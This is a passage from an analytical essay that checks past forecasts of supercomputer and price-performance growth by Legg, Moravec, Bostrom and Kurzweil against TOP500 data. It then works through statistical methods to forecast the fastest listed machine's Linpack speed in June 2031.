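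Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind in 2010, made the opposite forecast to Simon's. His late-2009 blog post *Tick, tock, tick, tock… BING* (Legg, 2009) plotted estimated Linpack scores for the fastest computers of the previous fifty years, along with two partly built machines and a speculative exascale machine for 2019. Legg expected about 10¹⁸ FLOP/s by 2020. Fugaku held the record at the end of that year with 0.442 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s, so the forecast was 2.3 times too high. Measured against Summit, the record holder a year earlier, it would have been 6.7 times too high.

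Legg also expected 10²⁰ FLOP/s before 2030, even if growth slowed a bit. His chart used Linpack, and reaching that speed on Linpack would take 45-fold growth in about three years, which is very unlikely. In 16-bit arithmetic, however, Colossus had already reached about 2 × 10²⁰ by March 2025, so Legg's forecast was a better guide than Simon's scepticism to how much computing AI developers would have.

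### Hardware to match the human brain

The earlier forecasts needed both a trend and an estimate of how much computing the brain does. In *When will computer hardware match the human brain?* (1998), Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, started from the retina, which he estimated detects edges and motion at a million points, ten times a second. A robot vision program needs about 100 instructions for each detection, so matching the retina takes a billion instructions per second. The brain is about 100,000 times as large as the retina, which gives 10¹⁴ instructions per second for the whole brain.

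The inventor Ray Kurzweil instead counted the connections between neurons. In *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (2001), he multiplied 100 billion neurons by 1,000 connections each and 200 calculations per second per connection, and got 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?* (1998), the philosopher Nick Bostrom took Moravec's figure as a lower bound. For an upper bound, he multiplied 100 billion neurons by 5,000 synapses each, 100 signals per second and 5 bits per signal, and rounded the product, 2.5 × 10¹⁷, to 10¹⁷.

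Bostrom's forecast is the clearest example of one made from a record machine. It starts from the fastest supercomputer of December 1997, at 1.5 × 10¹² operations per second, and uses doubling times of 18 months, the usual figure for Moore's law at the time, and 12 months, which he took from "the most recent data points". He calculated that computers would reach the lower bound between 2004 and 2008 and the upper bound between 2015 and 2024. The upper-bound dates fit the unrounded figure of 2.5 × 10¹⁷. With the rounded figure of 10¹⁷, his inputs give the end of 2013 and the end of 2021.

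The next table compares the dates for supercomputers with the TOP500, counting each operation or instruction as one FLOP. Kurzweil's date of 2009 comes from his 1999 book *The Age of Spiritual Machines*, as quoted in his *How My Predictions Are Faring* (2010).

| Forecast | Speed (per second) | Date given | Date reached on Linpack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec (1998) | 10¹⁴ | within about ten years | 2005 |
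| Bostrom (1998), lower bound | 10¹⁴ | 2004–2008 | 2005 |
| Bostrom (1998), upper bound | 10¹⁷ | 2015–2024 | June 2018 |
| Kurzweil (1999) | 2 × 10¹⁶ | 2009 | June 2013 |
| Kurzweil (2001) | 2 × 10¹⁶ | by 2010 | June 2013 |

Moravec's and Bostrom's forecasts did well. Bostrom's upper range still holds if the target is the unrounded figure of 2.5 × 10¹⁷, which Fugaku passed in June 2020. A forecast that holds twenty years ahead is a success for the method. It worked because the range was wide, with the two doubling times giving speeds more than 100 times apart by June 2018.

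Bostrom's two rates can also be used to test forecasts based on the latest machines. By November 2026, doubling every 12 months from 1.5 × 10¹² would give 7.6 × 10²⁰ operations per second, about 350 times LineShine's speed. Doubling every 18 months would give 9.5 × 10¹⁷, which is too low by a factor of 2.3. The older, slower rate was far more accurate over 29 years, although Bostrom never proposed extrapolating that far. He thought that Moore's law had little predictive power beyond about fifteen years and that forecasts further ahead should rest on physical feasibility.

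Kurzweil's dates for supercomputers were too early for a different reason. ASCI Red's best speed while it led the list was 2.4 teraflop/s, in June 2000. Doubling that every year for ten years gives 2.4 petaflop/s, far below the 20 he needed. The 2001 essay relied on Blue Gene, which IBM was building and expected to run at a petaflop/s by 2005. If it had arrived on time, yearly doubling would have reached 20 petaflop/s in 2009. BlueGene/L ran at 0.28 petaflop/s in November 2005, and no machine reached a petaflop/s until Roadrunner.

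Bostrom made the same mistake in an August 2000 postscript to his paper, citing the planned Blue Gene as a sign that hardware was moving "somewhat faster than expected". He left his original dates unchanged, so the mistake did not affect his forecast.

Moravec had been making such forecasts since the 1970s, and they show how much depends on assumptions about funding. In *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future*, Moravec (1978) estimated that existing computers were a million times less powerful than the brain and argued that the gap could close in ten years, which would have meant about 10¹² operations per second by 1988. In *Robot Predictions Evolution*, Moravec (2004) recalls that this forecast assumed an effort on the scale of the Apollo programme, costing a few billion dollars. By the end of the 1970s it was clear that no such project was coming, so he allowed about twenty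 years, assuming as much effort as the weapons laboratories made. ASCI Red, a machine from a US defence programme, passed 10¹² operations per second in 1997.

By then Moravec had raised the requirement to 10¹⁴. Bostrom's 2005 postscript cites a much higher figure, about 2 × 10¹⁹, for simulating every neuron in detail, based on the plans of the Blue Brain project. In 2013 Simon estimated that simulating a whole human brain in real time would take 1–10 exaflop/s. The highest of these estimates is more than five orders of magnitude above the lowest, a gap that would take 23 years to close even at the No. 1 series' long-run growth rate. Uncertainty about the brain's computing requirement therefore affects these forecasts more than most errors in the trend do.

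The hardware dates predict only when computers would be powerful enough for human-level AI, though readers often treat them as dates for human-level AI itself. Kurzweil wrote that enough hardware was "a necessary but not sufficient condition". Bostrom guessed separately that neuroscience would supply the basic principles by about 2012, and in 2008 he gave less than a 50% chance of superintelligence by 2033. Legg also made a separate forecast for human-level AI, putting it most likely around 2025, with a 90% range of 2018 to 2036. Whether those forecasts were right depends on algorithms and on how intelligence is defined, so a correct hardware date does little to support them.

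### Kurzweil's grades for his own forecasts

Systematic checks of computing forecasts are rare, and the largest one here is Kurzweil's review of his own 147 predictions for 2009 from *The Age of Spiritual Machines*. He graded 115 of them correct, 12 "essentially correct", 17 partially correct and 3 wrong. He reports a success rate of 86%, which counts the first two groups as successes.

Two of Kurzweil's 147 predictions are about the speed of a single machine. One was that supercomputers would match the brain's 20 petaflop/s, and he graded it "essentially correct". As evidence he cited Roadrunner, which ran at just over one petaflop/s, about 18 times too slow, and IBM's Sequoia, a 20-petaflop/s machine then under construction. He argued that he had made his predictions for decades rather than single years, so a prediction that came a few years early should count as nearly right.

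That is a defensible way to grade a prediction about when a product will appear, but not a trend, because almost any error in a trend becomes small if the forecaster waits a few years for the machines to catch up. The percentage also counts an 18-fold error in speed the same as a small mistake about electronic books, so it doesn't measure how accurate his hardware trends were. Farmer and Lafond's backtests are much better evidence because they recorded the size of every error and chose the forecasts by rule.

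Kurzweil's other prediction was that a $1,000 personal computer would perform about a trillion calculations per second. He graded it correct, citing graphics cards that cost about $500 and had a peak speed of 0.9 trillion. Peak speeds overstate actual performance, but the forecast was good even if the actual speed was half as high. This forecast of what a fixed sum would buy was much more accurate than his forecast of the largest machine.

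### What $1,000 would buy

Moravec cared more about cheap computers than about supercomputers. He thought nobody would dedicate a $20 million machine to imitating one human when millions of people were available, so AI research would have to wait for affordable hardware. He expected robots with brain-like hardware to make economic sense once that hardware cost about $1,000. He misjudged demand, since the largest computers in the world now exist to train and run AI.

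To estimate when suitable computers would appear, Moravec plotted the computing speed that $1,000 would buy, using 150 computers from 1900 to 1997. The doubling time had shrunk from two years after the Second World War to 18 months in the 1980s and 12 months in the late 1990s. He saw no sign of a slowdown and thought, from the graph, that the doubling time might shrink further. He wrote that suitable computers would appear in the 2020s at "the present rate".

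Kurzweil drew a similar chart with 49 famous machines. Speed per dollar had doubled every three years from 1910 to 1950, every two years until 1966, and every year by 2001. Kurzweil concluded that the growth rate was itself growing exponentially. His explanation was that better computers help people design the next generation, while spending on computing also rises exponentially. His fitted curve is

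log₁₀(calculations per second for $1,000) = 6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11

This curve's doubling time falls from about four years in 1900 to 14 months in 2000 and 11 months in 2023, when the curve reaches 1.1 × 10¹⁶. Kurzweil's 2001 essay gives 2023 as the year for reaching 2 × 10¹⁶ calculations per second, his estimate for the brain. *The Law of Accelerating Returns Revisited*, in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), uses a lower estimate of 10¹⁶ and still gives 2023. Halving the requirement barely changes the date because the curve doubles in less than a year by then.

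Colossus 2 allows a rough check of Moravec's and Kurzweil's forecasts. It has about 1.5 × 10²¹ FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic and probably cost $49 billion, so $1,000 pays for about 3 × 10¹³ FLOP/s. That is about a third of Moravec's requirement, with three years of the decade left. Moravec may well be right, or his date may be only a few years too early. Kurzweil's forecast of 10¹⁶ for 2023 is still more than 300 times too high three years later.

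The comparison is imprecise. The $49 billion includes buildings, and AI chips sell at high margins, so a home computer may provide more computing per dollar. On the other hand, 16-bit operations are easier than most operations counted in the old charts. Kurzweil partly allowed for this, because his figures from 2000 onwards count simplified neural-network calculations, which he took to be at least 100 times cheaper than ordinary ones. Without that advantage, his 2001 forecast for 2023 would fall to 2 × 10¹⁴. But AI chips are built for these simplified calculations, so his forecast should not be reduced for this comparison.

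Kurzweil argued that even an error of several orders of magnitude in his estimate for the brain would move his dates by only a few years. He calculated that an error of a factor of 100 would shift them by about six years. If price-performance grows at its recent rate of 1.3 times a year, the same error shifts them by more than seventeen years. The dates looked insensitive to his other assumptions because he had assumed very fast growth.

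### Two centuries of computing

In *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (2007), the economist William Nordhaus studied a longer period and measured what computers could do rather than the progress of their components. He found that performance had improved between 1.7 trillion and 76 trillion times since people calculated by hand, depending on the standard. These figures differ by a factor of 45, so even this much history leaves wide uncertainty about the past. Earlier studies also disagreed about how fast computer prices fell. Nordhaus reports initial estimates of 15–30% a year and more recent ones of 25–45%.

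Nordhaus also found a major break in the trend around the Second World War. *The Progress of Computing* (Nordhaus 2002), an earlier version of the study, puts the improvement over the whole century before the war at perhaps a factor of ten. Moravec estimated a thousandfold improvement between 1900 and 1940 alone.

This disagreement about old calculators affects forecasts. If progress was already substantial before the war and then gradually sped up, a curve like Kurzweil's fits naturally and predicts further acceleration. If there was little progress before the war and it suddenly sped up during it, two straight lines fit better, and the second gives no reason to expect the doubling time to keep shrinking. Price-performance has since grown more slowly than in the 1990s, so the straight lines have been more accurate, although they didn't predict the slowdown either.

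The 2002 version puts the gain since 1900 at one trillion to five trillion times, or 30–35% a year. Almost all of it came after 1945. Spread over the 55 years to 2000, that gain implies a doubling time of roughly 16 to 18 months. Nordhaus didn't offer these rates as forecasts, but they are useful to compare with the others. Moravec put personal computers at a little over 10⁸ instructions per second in 1997. The next table starts from 10⁸ instructions per second for $1,000 and applies each growth rate for 29 years.

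| Growth rate | Forecast for $1,000 in 2026 (per second) | Compared with 3 × 10¹³ |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling every 12 months, from the newest machines of the 1990s | 5 × 10¹⁶ | 1,800 times too high |
| Doubling every 18 months, as in the 1980s | 7 × 10¹³ | 2 times too high |
| Nordhaus, 1945–2000 | 6 × 10¹³ to 5 × 10¹⁴ | 2–17 times too high |
| Nordhaus, average since 1900 | 2 × 10¹¹ to 6 × 10¹¹ | 50–150 times too low |

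The starting point and the outcome could each be off by a factor of several, so the table doesn't show which of the two middle forecasts was more accurate. The other two were clearly worse. The forecast from the newest machines had by far the largest error, but the one from the longest series also did badly because it averages two very different periods. As with the TOP500, old data help only if they come from after the last big change.

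In the mid-1980s, Moravec made the opposite error. He used the fall in computing costs up to then to predict that a $10,000 computer would reach 10¹³ operations per second by about 2020 or 2030. By Kurzweil's figures, $1,000 bought a tenth of that speed in 2009, so the forecast was at least ten years too late. Costs fell faster in the 1990s than Moravec had assumed, but forecasts based on 1990s data then turned out too fast. The 18-month rate did best in both tests, though in 1998 the newest data seemed to show that it was out of date. Bostrom's range was right because he kept this rate as one end of it anyway.

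## A worked forecast of the fastest listed machine in 2031

Suppose someone wants to forecast the Linpack speed of the machine that will lead the TOP500 in June 2031, five years after LineShine's debut at 2.198 exaflop/s. The simplest method is to draw a line through the debut speeds of an earlier leader and LineShine, then extend it to 2031. The next table does this for three earlier leaders.

| Start of window | Growth to June 2026 | Slope (OOM per year) | Doubling time | Forecast for June 2031 | Date for 10 exaflop/s |
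|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier, June 2022 | 2.0 times | 0.075 | 48 months | 5.2 exaflop/s | early 2035 |
| Tianhe-2, June 2013 | 65 times | 0.139 | 26 months | 10.9 exaflop/s | early 2031 |
| CM-5, June 1993 | 37 million times | 0.229 | 16 months | 30.8 exaflop/s | spring 2029 |

Extrapolating from the first row alone puts a 10-exaflop/s machine almost nine years away and suggests that supercomputing has nearly stalled, while extrapolating from the last row alone puts it less than three years away. Both lines use correct data and end at the same point.

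The forecast from the shortest window is the most sensitive to its starting date. That window starts at Frontier's debut, just after the top speed had jumped 2.5-fold. Starting one list earlier, in November 2021, when Fugaku still led, raises the forecast from 5.2 to 12.7 exaflop/s. The 13-year window is probably the best of the three because it starts near the last clear change in the growth rate. But a single trend line is a weak basis for a forecast, and forecasters have several methods for series this short and noisy.

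### Assuming no growth

The first method is to forecast that nothing will change:

forecast = current speed

That gives 2.2 exaflop/s. Its main use is as a baseline, since a method that can't beat it isn't worth using.

The baseline forecast of no change is harder to beat than it sounds. *The M3-Competition* (Makridakis and Hibon, 2000) tested 24 forecasting methods on 3,003 series by comparing their forecasts with data the organisers had held back. On the 645 yearly series, forecasts up to six years ahead that assumed no change had an average error of 17.9%, compared with 19.3% for Holt's method, a standard method that extends the recent trend in a straight line.

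Most of those series came from business and economics and grew far more slowly than computing speed. On the No. 1 series, extending the trend has clearly beaten the no-growth forecast. For the no-growth forecast to be right in 2031, LineShine would have to lead eleven lists in a row at the same speed. No machine has led more than seven in a row, so the chance is perhaps 2%.

Past growth gives a more useful guide to the low end. The top speed has always grown at least 3.6-fold between one June list and the June list five years later, and it grew least from 2013 to 2018. Growth of 3.6-fold from LineShine's speed would give 7.9 exaflop/s in 2031. But the 3.6-fold minimum will probably fall soon. The five years from June 2022 will set a new low unless a machine with at least 4.0 exaflop/s, 3.6 times Frontier's debut speed, leads the June 2027 list.

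### Damping the trend

A damped trend lets growth continue but shrinks it by a fixed fraction each year. Gardner and McKenzie (1985) proposed the method in *Forecasting Trends in Time Series*. Applied to the logarithm of speed, it is

log₁₀(forecast) = log₁₀(current speed) + b × (φ + φ² + … + φʰ)

where b is the current growth in OOM per year, h is the number of years ahead and φ is a number slightly below 1. With φ = 1 this is the ordinary straight line, and with φ = 0 it is the no-growth baseline.

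In the M3 competition, damping the trend cut the average error on yearly series from 19.3% to 17.2%, enough to beat the no-change forecast. The gain was largest at the longest horizons, as expected if trends tend to weaken.

Damping would also have improved forecasts of the No. 1 series. With φ = 0.95, a trend joining the ends of the previous ten years would have missed by a typical factor of 2.2 over five years, compared with 2.6 without damping, and by 3.3 over ten years, compared with 7.8. These figures overstate the benefit of damping, because growth happened to slow in the middle of the test, and anything that lowered the forecasts would have made them more accurate. For the forecasts made from 2003 to 2008, whose outcomes came before growth had slowed much, damping raised the typical five-year miss from 2.1 to 2.3.

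The past slowdown gives a rough value for φ. Growth averaged 0.288 OOM per year from 1993 to 2013 and 0.139 since then, and the midpoints of those two periods are 16.5 years apart. If the decline was smooth, growth shrank by about 4% a year, so φ = 0.957. With a starting rate of 0.139 OOM per year, the formula gives growth of 0.61 OOM over five years and a forecast of 9.0 exaflop/s.

The better forecast is 9.0 exaflop/s, which uses the average growth rate since 2013. Growth was slower from 2013 to 2018 than from 2018 to 2026, so the data don't show a smooth decline after 2013, and a single drop around that year fits at least as well. If growth has been shrinking smoothly, the average overstates today's rate, which would be about 0.105, and the forecast would be 6.3 exaflop/s.

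### Averaging the windows

If no window is clearly right, a forecaster can use several and average the results. Averaging the logarithms of the three forecasts in the table gives 12.1 exaflop/s. Averaging the speeds themselves gives 15.7 exaflop/s, because the largest forecast has more influence on the result. The logarithmic average is more sensible for a quantity that grows by percentages.

Combining forecasts has a mathematical guarantee behind it. For n forecasts f₁ to fₙ with average f̄, and an outcome y,

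(f̄ − y)² = average of (fᵢ − y)² − average of (fᵢ − f̄)²

The last term can't be negative, so the squared error of the average is never larger than the average squared error of the separate forecasts, which is the squared error to expect from picking one at random. The more the forecasts disagree, the more averaging reduces the squared error. Here the last term is 0.10 (in squared OOM), whatever speed the 2031 leader turns out to have. The best single forecast may still be more accurate than the average.

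The M-competitions also support combining forecasts. In the first, which used 1,001 series, combinations were on average more accurate than the methods that went into them. In M3, a plain average of three simple methods had an error of 17.1% on yearly data, slightly below that of the damped trend alone. *The M4 Competition* (Makridakis, Spiliotis and Assimakopoulos, 2018) reports that twelve of the seventeen most accurate methods on 100,000 series were combinations.

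Averaging helps less for record machines. Each November from 2003 to 2021, the average of three forecasts (based on the past five years, the past ten and the full history) typically missed by a factor of 2.5 five years ahead. The best forecast alone, from the full history, also missed by a factor of 2.5, and the worst missed by 2.8. So averaging did as well as the best forecast, which nobody could have identified beforehand. It couldn't do much better because the forecasts share data, and all three were too high when growth slowed after 2013.

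### Borrowing a growth rate

A fourth method is to pull an uncertain slope towards the slope of a longer or steadier series. A standard formula for this is

slope = w × own slope + (1 − w) × borrowed slope, with w = τ² / (τ² + σ²)

Here σ is the standard error of the series' own slope, and τ is how far its true slope is likely to differ from the borrowed slope. The series' own slope gets little weight when σ is large.

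Efron and Morris (1977), in *Stein's Paradox in Statistics*, used 18 baseball players' batting averages after their first 45 at-bats of the 1970 season to predict each player's average for the rest of it. Pulling every player's average towards the group's cut the total squared error to less than a third of what it was with the players' own early averages. A couple of machines are weak evidence about a trend in the same way that a few good weeks are about a player.

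The No. 1 series has a slope of 0.075 OOM per year since June 2022. Under the random walk, its standard error is 0.21/√4, or 0.105, which is larger than the slope. The combined speed of all 500 machines has grown much more steadily, by 0.153 OOM per year since 2014. Growth rates at different ranks since 2014 differ by about 0.02, and setting τ at 0.05 allows the growth rate at No. 1 to differ by more than that. The No. 1 slope then gets a weight w of 0.18, so the blended slope is 0.139 and the forecast for 2031 is 10.8 exaflop/s.

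That nearly matches the result from the 13-year window, but the agreement gives less support than it seems to because the leading machines make up so much of the total. Using No. 500's slower growth rate of 0.108 instead gives 7.1 exaflop/s.

The damped trend gives 9.0 exaflop/s, the average of the windows gives 12.1, and the borrowed rate gives 10.8. Their geometric mean is 10.6 exaflop/s. None of these methods uses information about planned machines.

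### Machines already on order

A record machine takes years to order and build, so for the next two or three years contracts are usually better evidence than a fitted line. In mid-2021 the fastest machine on public order was El Capitan, with a promised speed of "2+ exaflops". A forecast of 2 exaflop/s for June 2026 would have been about 10% too low. Extending the previous ten years of No. 1 speeds would have given a forecast too high by a factor of 1.5, and extending the full history would have given one too high by a factor of 3.4. The forecast based on El Capitan was partly lucky, because that machine arrived late and its Linpack speed was lower than promised. LineShine, which no public plan mentioned, was the machine that passed 2 exaflop/s.

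The strongest announced candidate for 2031 is Discovery, which will replace Frontier at Oak Ridge National Laboratory (ORNL). ORNL says its four previous flagships, Jaguar, Titan, Summit and Frontier, all reached first place. It expects delivery of Discovery in 2028 and promises "significantly greater performance than Frontier" but gives no number. heise online's *Supercomputers* originally put Discovery in 2027, then added a correction from the chipmaker AMD that it would begin operating in 2029, so a forecast using the original date would have been two years too early.

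WikiChip's *Discovery (OLCF-6)* gives a peak of 2 to 4 exaflop/s. This is weak evidence, because WikiChip is written by volunteers and its date of 2027–2028 predates the current schedule. The bottom of the range can't be right, since TOP500 lists Frontier's peak as 2.06 exaflop/s. At El Capitan's ratio of Linpack to peak speed, a peak of 4 exaflop/s would mean 2.6 exaflop/s on Linpack, only slightly faster than LineShine.

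An estimate based on the budget is higher. If Discovery costs about as much as El Capitan ($600 million) and price-performance keeps improving as it did between Summit and El Capitan, the machine would reach a little over 5 exaflop/s on Linpack by mid-2029. The $600 million budget is a guess. *AMD grabs over 40% of new TOP500 list for supercomputers* (Roach, 2026) reports a $1 billion deal between AMD and the US Department of Energy, but the deal covers both Discovery and a smaller machine called Lux.

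Japan's candidate is FugakuNEXT, the successor to Fugaku. *The Convergence of HPC AI and Quantum* (Matsuoka, 2025) presents a design whose graphics processors would have a combined 64-bit peak speed of at least 3.0 exaflop/s. At the Linpack efficiencies of El Capitan and LineShine, that minimum would give a Linpack speed between 1.9 and 2.4 exaflop/s, which might not be enough for first place even if the machine started running today.

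FugakuNEXT's builders have priorities other than Linpack speed. RIKEN's *Basic Design Technical Report for the New Flagship System “FugakuNEXT”* (2026) sets a target of 5 to 10 times Fugaku's effective speed on existing scientific programs, and peak speeds approaching a zettaflop/s (10²¹ operations per second) for AI. RIKEN expects the system to operate around 2030. FugakuNEXT would be an enormous jump on a chart of AI speed but might not appear on a Linpack chart.

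Two more public projects are harder to place:

- LUMI-AI, in Finland, should arrive in 2027 under a $450 million contract, according to Lilly (2026), in *AMD Wins Massive $450M Contract To Power Europe's LUMI-AI Computer*. At the same price-performance trend, that much money would buy about 2.7 exaflop/s by late 2027, enough for first place. But its buyers want it mainly for AI, and may have put the money into low-precision speed and memory.
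- A Japanese consortium called Noetra plans a 140-megawatt site with 27,500 of Nvidia's Rubin chips, as James (2026), in *Nvidia and Japan unveil world's first national AI infrastructure*, describes. If each chip matched an H100 in the Eagle system on Linpack, the site would reach about 1.1 exaflop/s, half of LineShine's speed, while using more than three times the power.

The forecast should allow for some delay in these dates. ORNL planned to deploy Lux in early 2026, and Roach reports that it first appeared on the November list, in 14th place. A one-year delay would still leave Discovery in time for June 2031, but it could push FugakuNEXT past the deadline.

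Unannounced machines matter more to the forecast than delays. In *AMD And Nvidia Are Neck And Neck In HPC Supercomputing*, Morgan (2026) suspects that China has several unlisted exascale machines, including OceanLight and Tianhe-3. Listing either of those two wouldn't change the record, because their peaks of 1.5 and 2.05 exaflop/s are below LineShine's Linpack speed, but a successor to one of them could set a new record. LineShine took first place roughly by using ordinary processors at very large scale, and Morgan thinks China has the money and electricity to build more machines this way, limited mainly by space and power.

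There are also fewer known plans for the years closest to the target date. The fastest listed machine in June 2031 could be one that nobody orders until 2028. Known orders therefore help a good deal in forecasting 2028 and 2029, but much less in forecasting the last two years.

### A median of 8 exaflop/s

The trend methods average 10.6 exaflop/s, and the best guess from public plans is a little over 5, for Discovery. Averaging the two with equal weights on a logarithmic scale gives 7.5. The only strong reason for equal weights is that simple averages have been hard to beat in the M-competitions. Because the plans leave out China and anything ordered after 2026, it seems reasonable to round up to a median of 8 exaflop/s.

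That is 3.6 times LineShine's speed, about the same as the slowest five-year growth so far. Growth this slow is plausible because the top speed has only doubled in the past four years, and neither of the flagship projects with a published 64-bit speed would deliver much more than LineShine does. Morgan blames the slow growth of the list on budgets more than technology. If that is right, a government could speed up growth by spending more, though a machine for 2031 would need the money within the next two or three years.

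Past forecast errors are a better guide to the 80% interval than the scatter around any of the lines. The damped ten-year trend with φ = 0.95 produced 19 five-year forecasts, and the middle 15 ranged from 2.7 times too high to 2.2 times too low. Errors of that size around a central forecast of 8 exaflop/s would give a range of 3.0 to 17 exaflop/s. The simple random walk would give a wider range, about 4.4 times either way, but its lower end of 1.8 exaflop/s is impossible because LineShine has already set a higher record.

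Discovery makes a result near 3 exaflop/s less likely than it would be based on past errors alone, so the lower end of the interval can rise to 3.5. The upper end should rise to 20, because a company could enter one of its AI clusters or TOP500 could change its rules. The forecast for June 2031 is a median of 8 exaflop/s, with an 80% interval from 3.5 to 20. The chance of a machine at 10 exaflop/s or more is a little under 40%.

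The interval is nearly as wide as the initial range of forecasts from the three windows, which ran from 5 to 31 exaflop/s. The extra work mostly moved the range down and attached a probability to it. The full history's forecast of 31 is now well outside the interval, although it can't be ruled out.

### What would change the forecast

The forecast should change even if no new record is set. If LineShine still leads in June 2028, three more years of growth at the rate since 2013 would take the record only to about 6 exaflop/s, and the median forecast should drop to about that level. If LUMI-AI or an unannounced machine passes 4 exaflop/s before June 2028, the median should rise to 10 exaflop/s or more.

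A published 64-bit speed for Discovery would improve this forecast most. At El Capitan's efficiency, a peak of 6 exaflop/s would mean nearly 4 exaflop/s on Linpack, which would raise the lower end of the interval to about the same figure. If the peak were close to 3 exaflop/s, the whole forecast would depend on unannounced machines.

The largest sudden change could come from redefining what counts as a 64-bit operation. Ozaki schemes split each long number into several short ones, multiply the pieces on a chip's fast low-precision units, and combine the results. TOP500 currently bars this emulation from its main ranking. ServerNews' *FP64 — это не Святой Грааль* (2026) reports that Satoshi Matsuoka, director of RIKEN's computing centre, has questioned whether scientific computing needs 64-bit hardware and defended an Ozaki scheme that runs on 8-bit arithmetic.

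AMD disagrees, arguing that emulation suits less than 10% of supercomputer workloads and triples memory use (Kampman, 2026, *AMD touts the advantages of native FP64 for HPC*). Both AMD and Matsuoka have a stake in the answer, since AMD sells a chip with native 64-bit units and Matsuoka's centre is building a machine with Nvidia chips that are far faster at low precision.

Counting emulated 64-bit arithmetic could raise the record a lot. Matsuoka's design for FugakuNEXT has an 8-bit speed of at least 300 exaflop/s. If emulating one 64-bit operation took thirty 8-bit operations (an illustrative figure), the machine's emulated peak would be at least 10 exaflop/s, more than three times its minimum native 64-bit peak. A forecaster should decide now whether such a result would count. The forecast above assumes the present rule holds, with a small allowance at the top of the range for a rule change.

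A commercial entry would have a similar effect. If SpaceX submitted Colossus and it ran at the estimated 7 to 8 exaflop/s, the record would immediately rise close to the 2031 median without anyone building a new machine.

### Questions for someone else's compute trend

- Which published number, on which date, would prove the forecast wrong?
- What happens if the window starts one record earlier or later?
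- Has the same method beaten a no-growth forecast on past data, at the same horizon?
- Does the margin of error come from how far past forecasts missed, or only from how closely the old points follow the line?
- Does the forecast reach further ahead than the data reach back?
- What would the last machine on the line cost, how much power would it need, and who would pay for it?
- What have buyers already ordered? If the line passes far above every known order in the next two years, the author should be able to name the kind of buyer who will close the gap.
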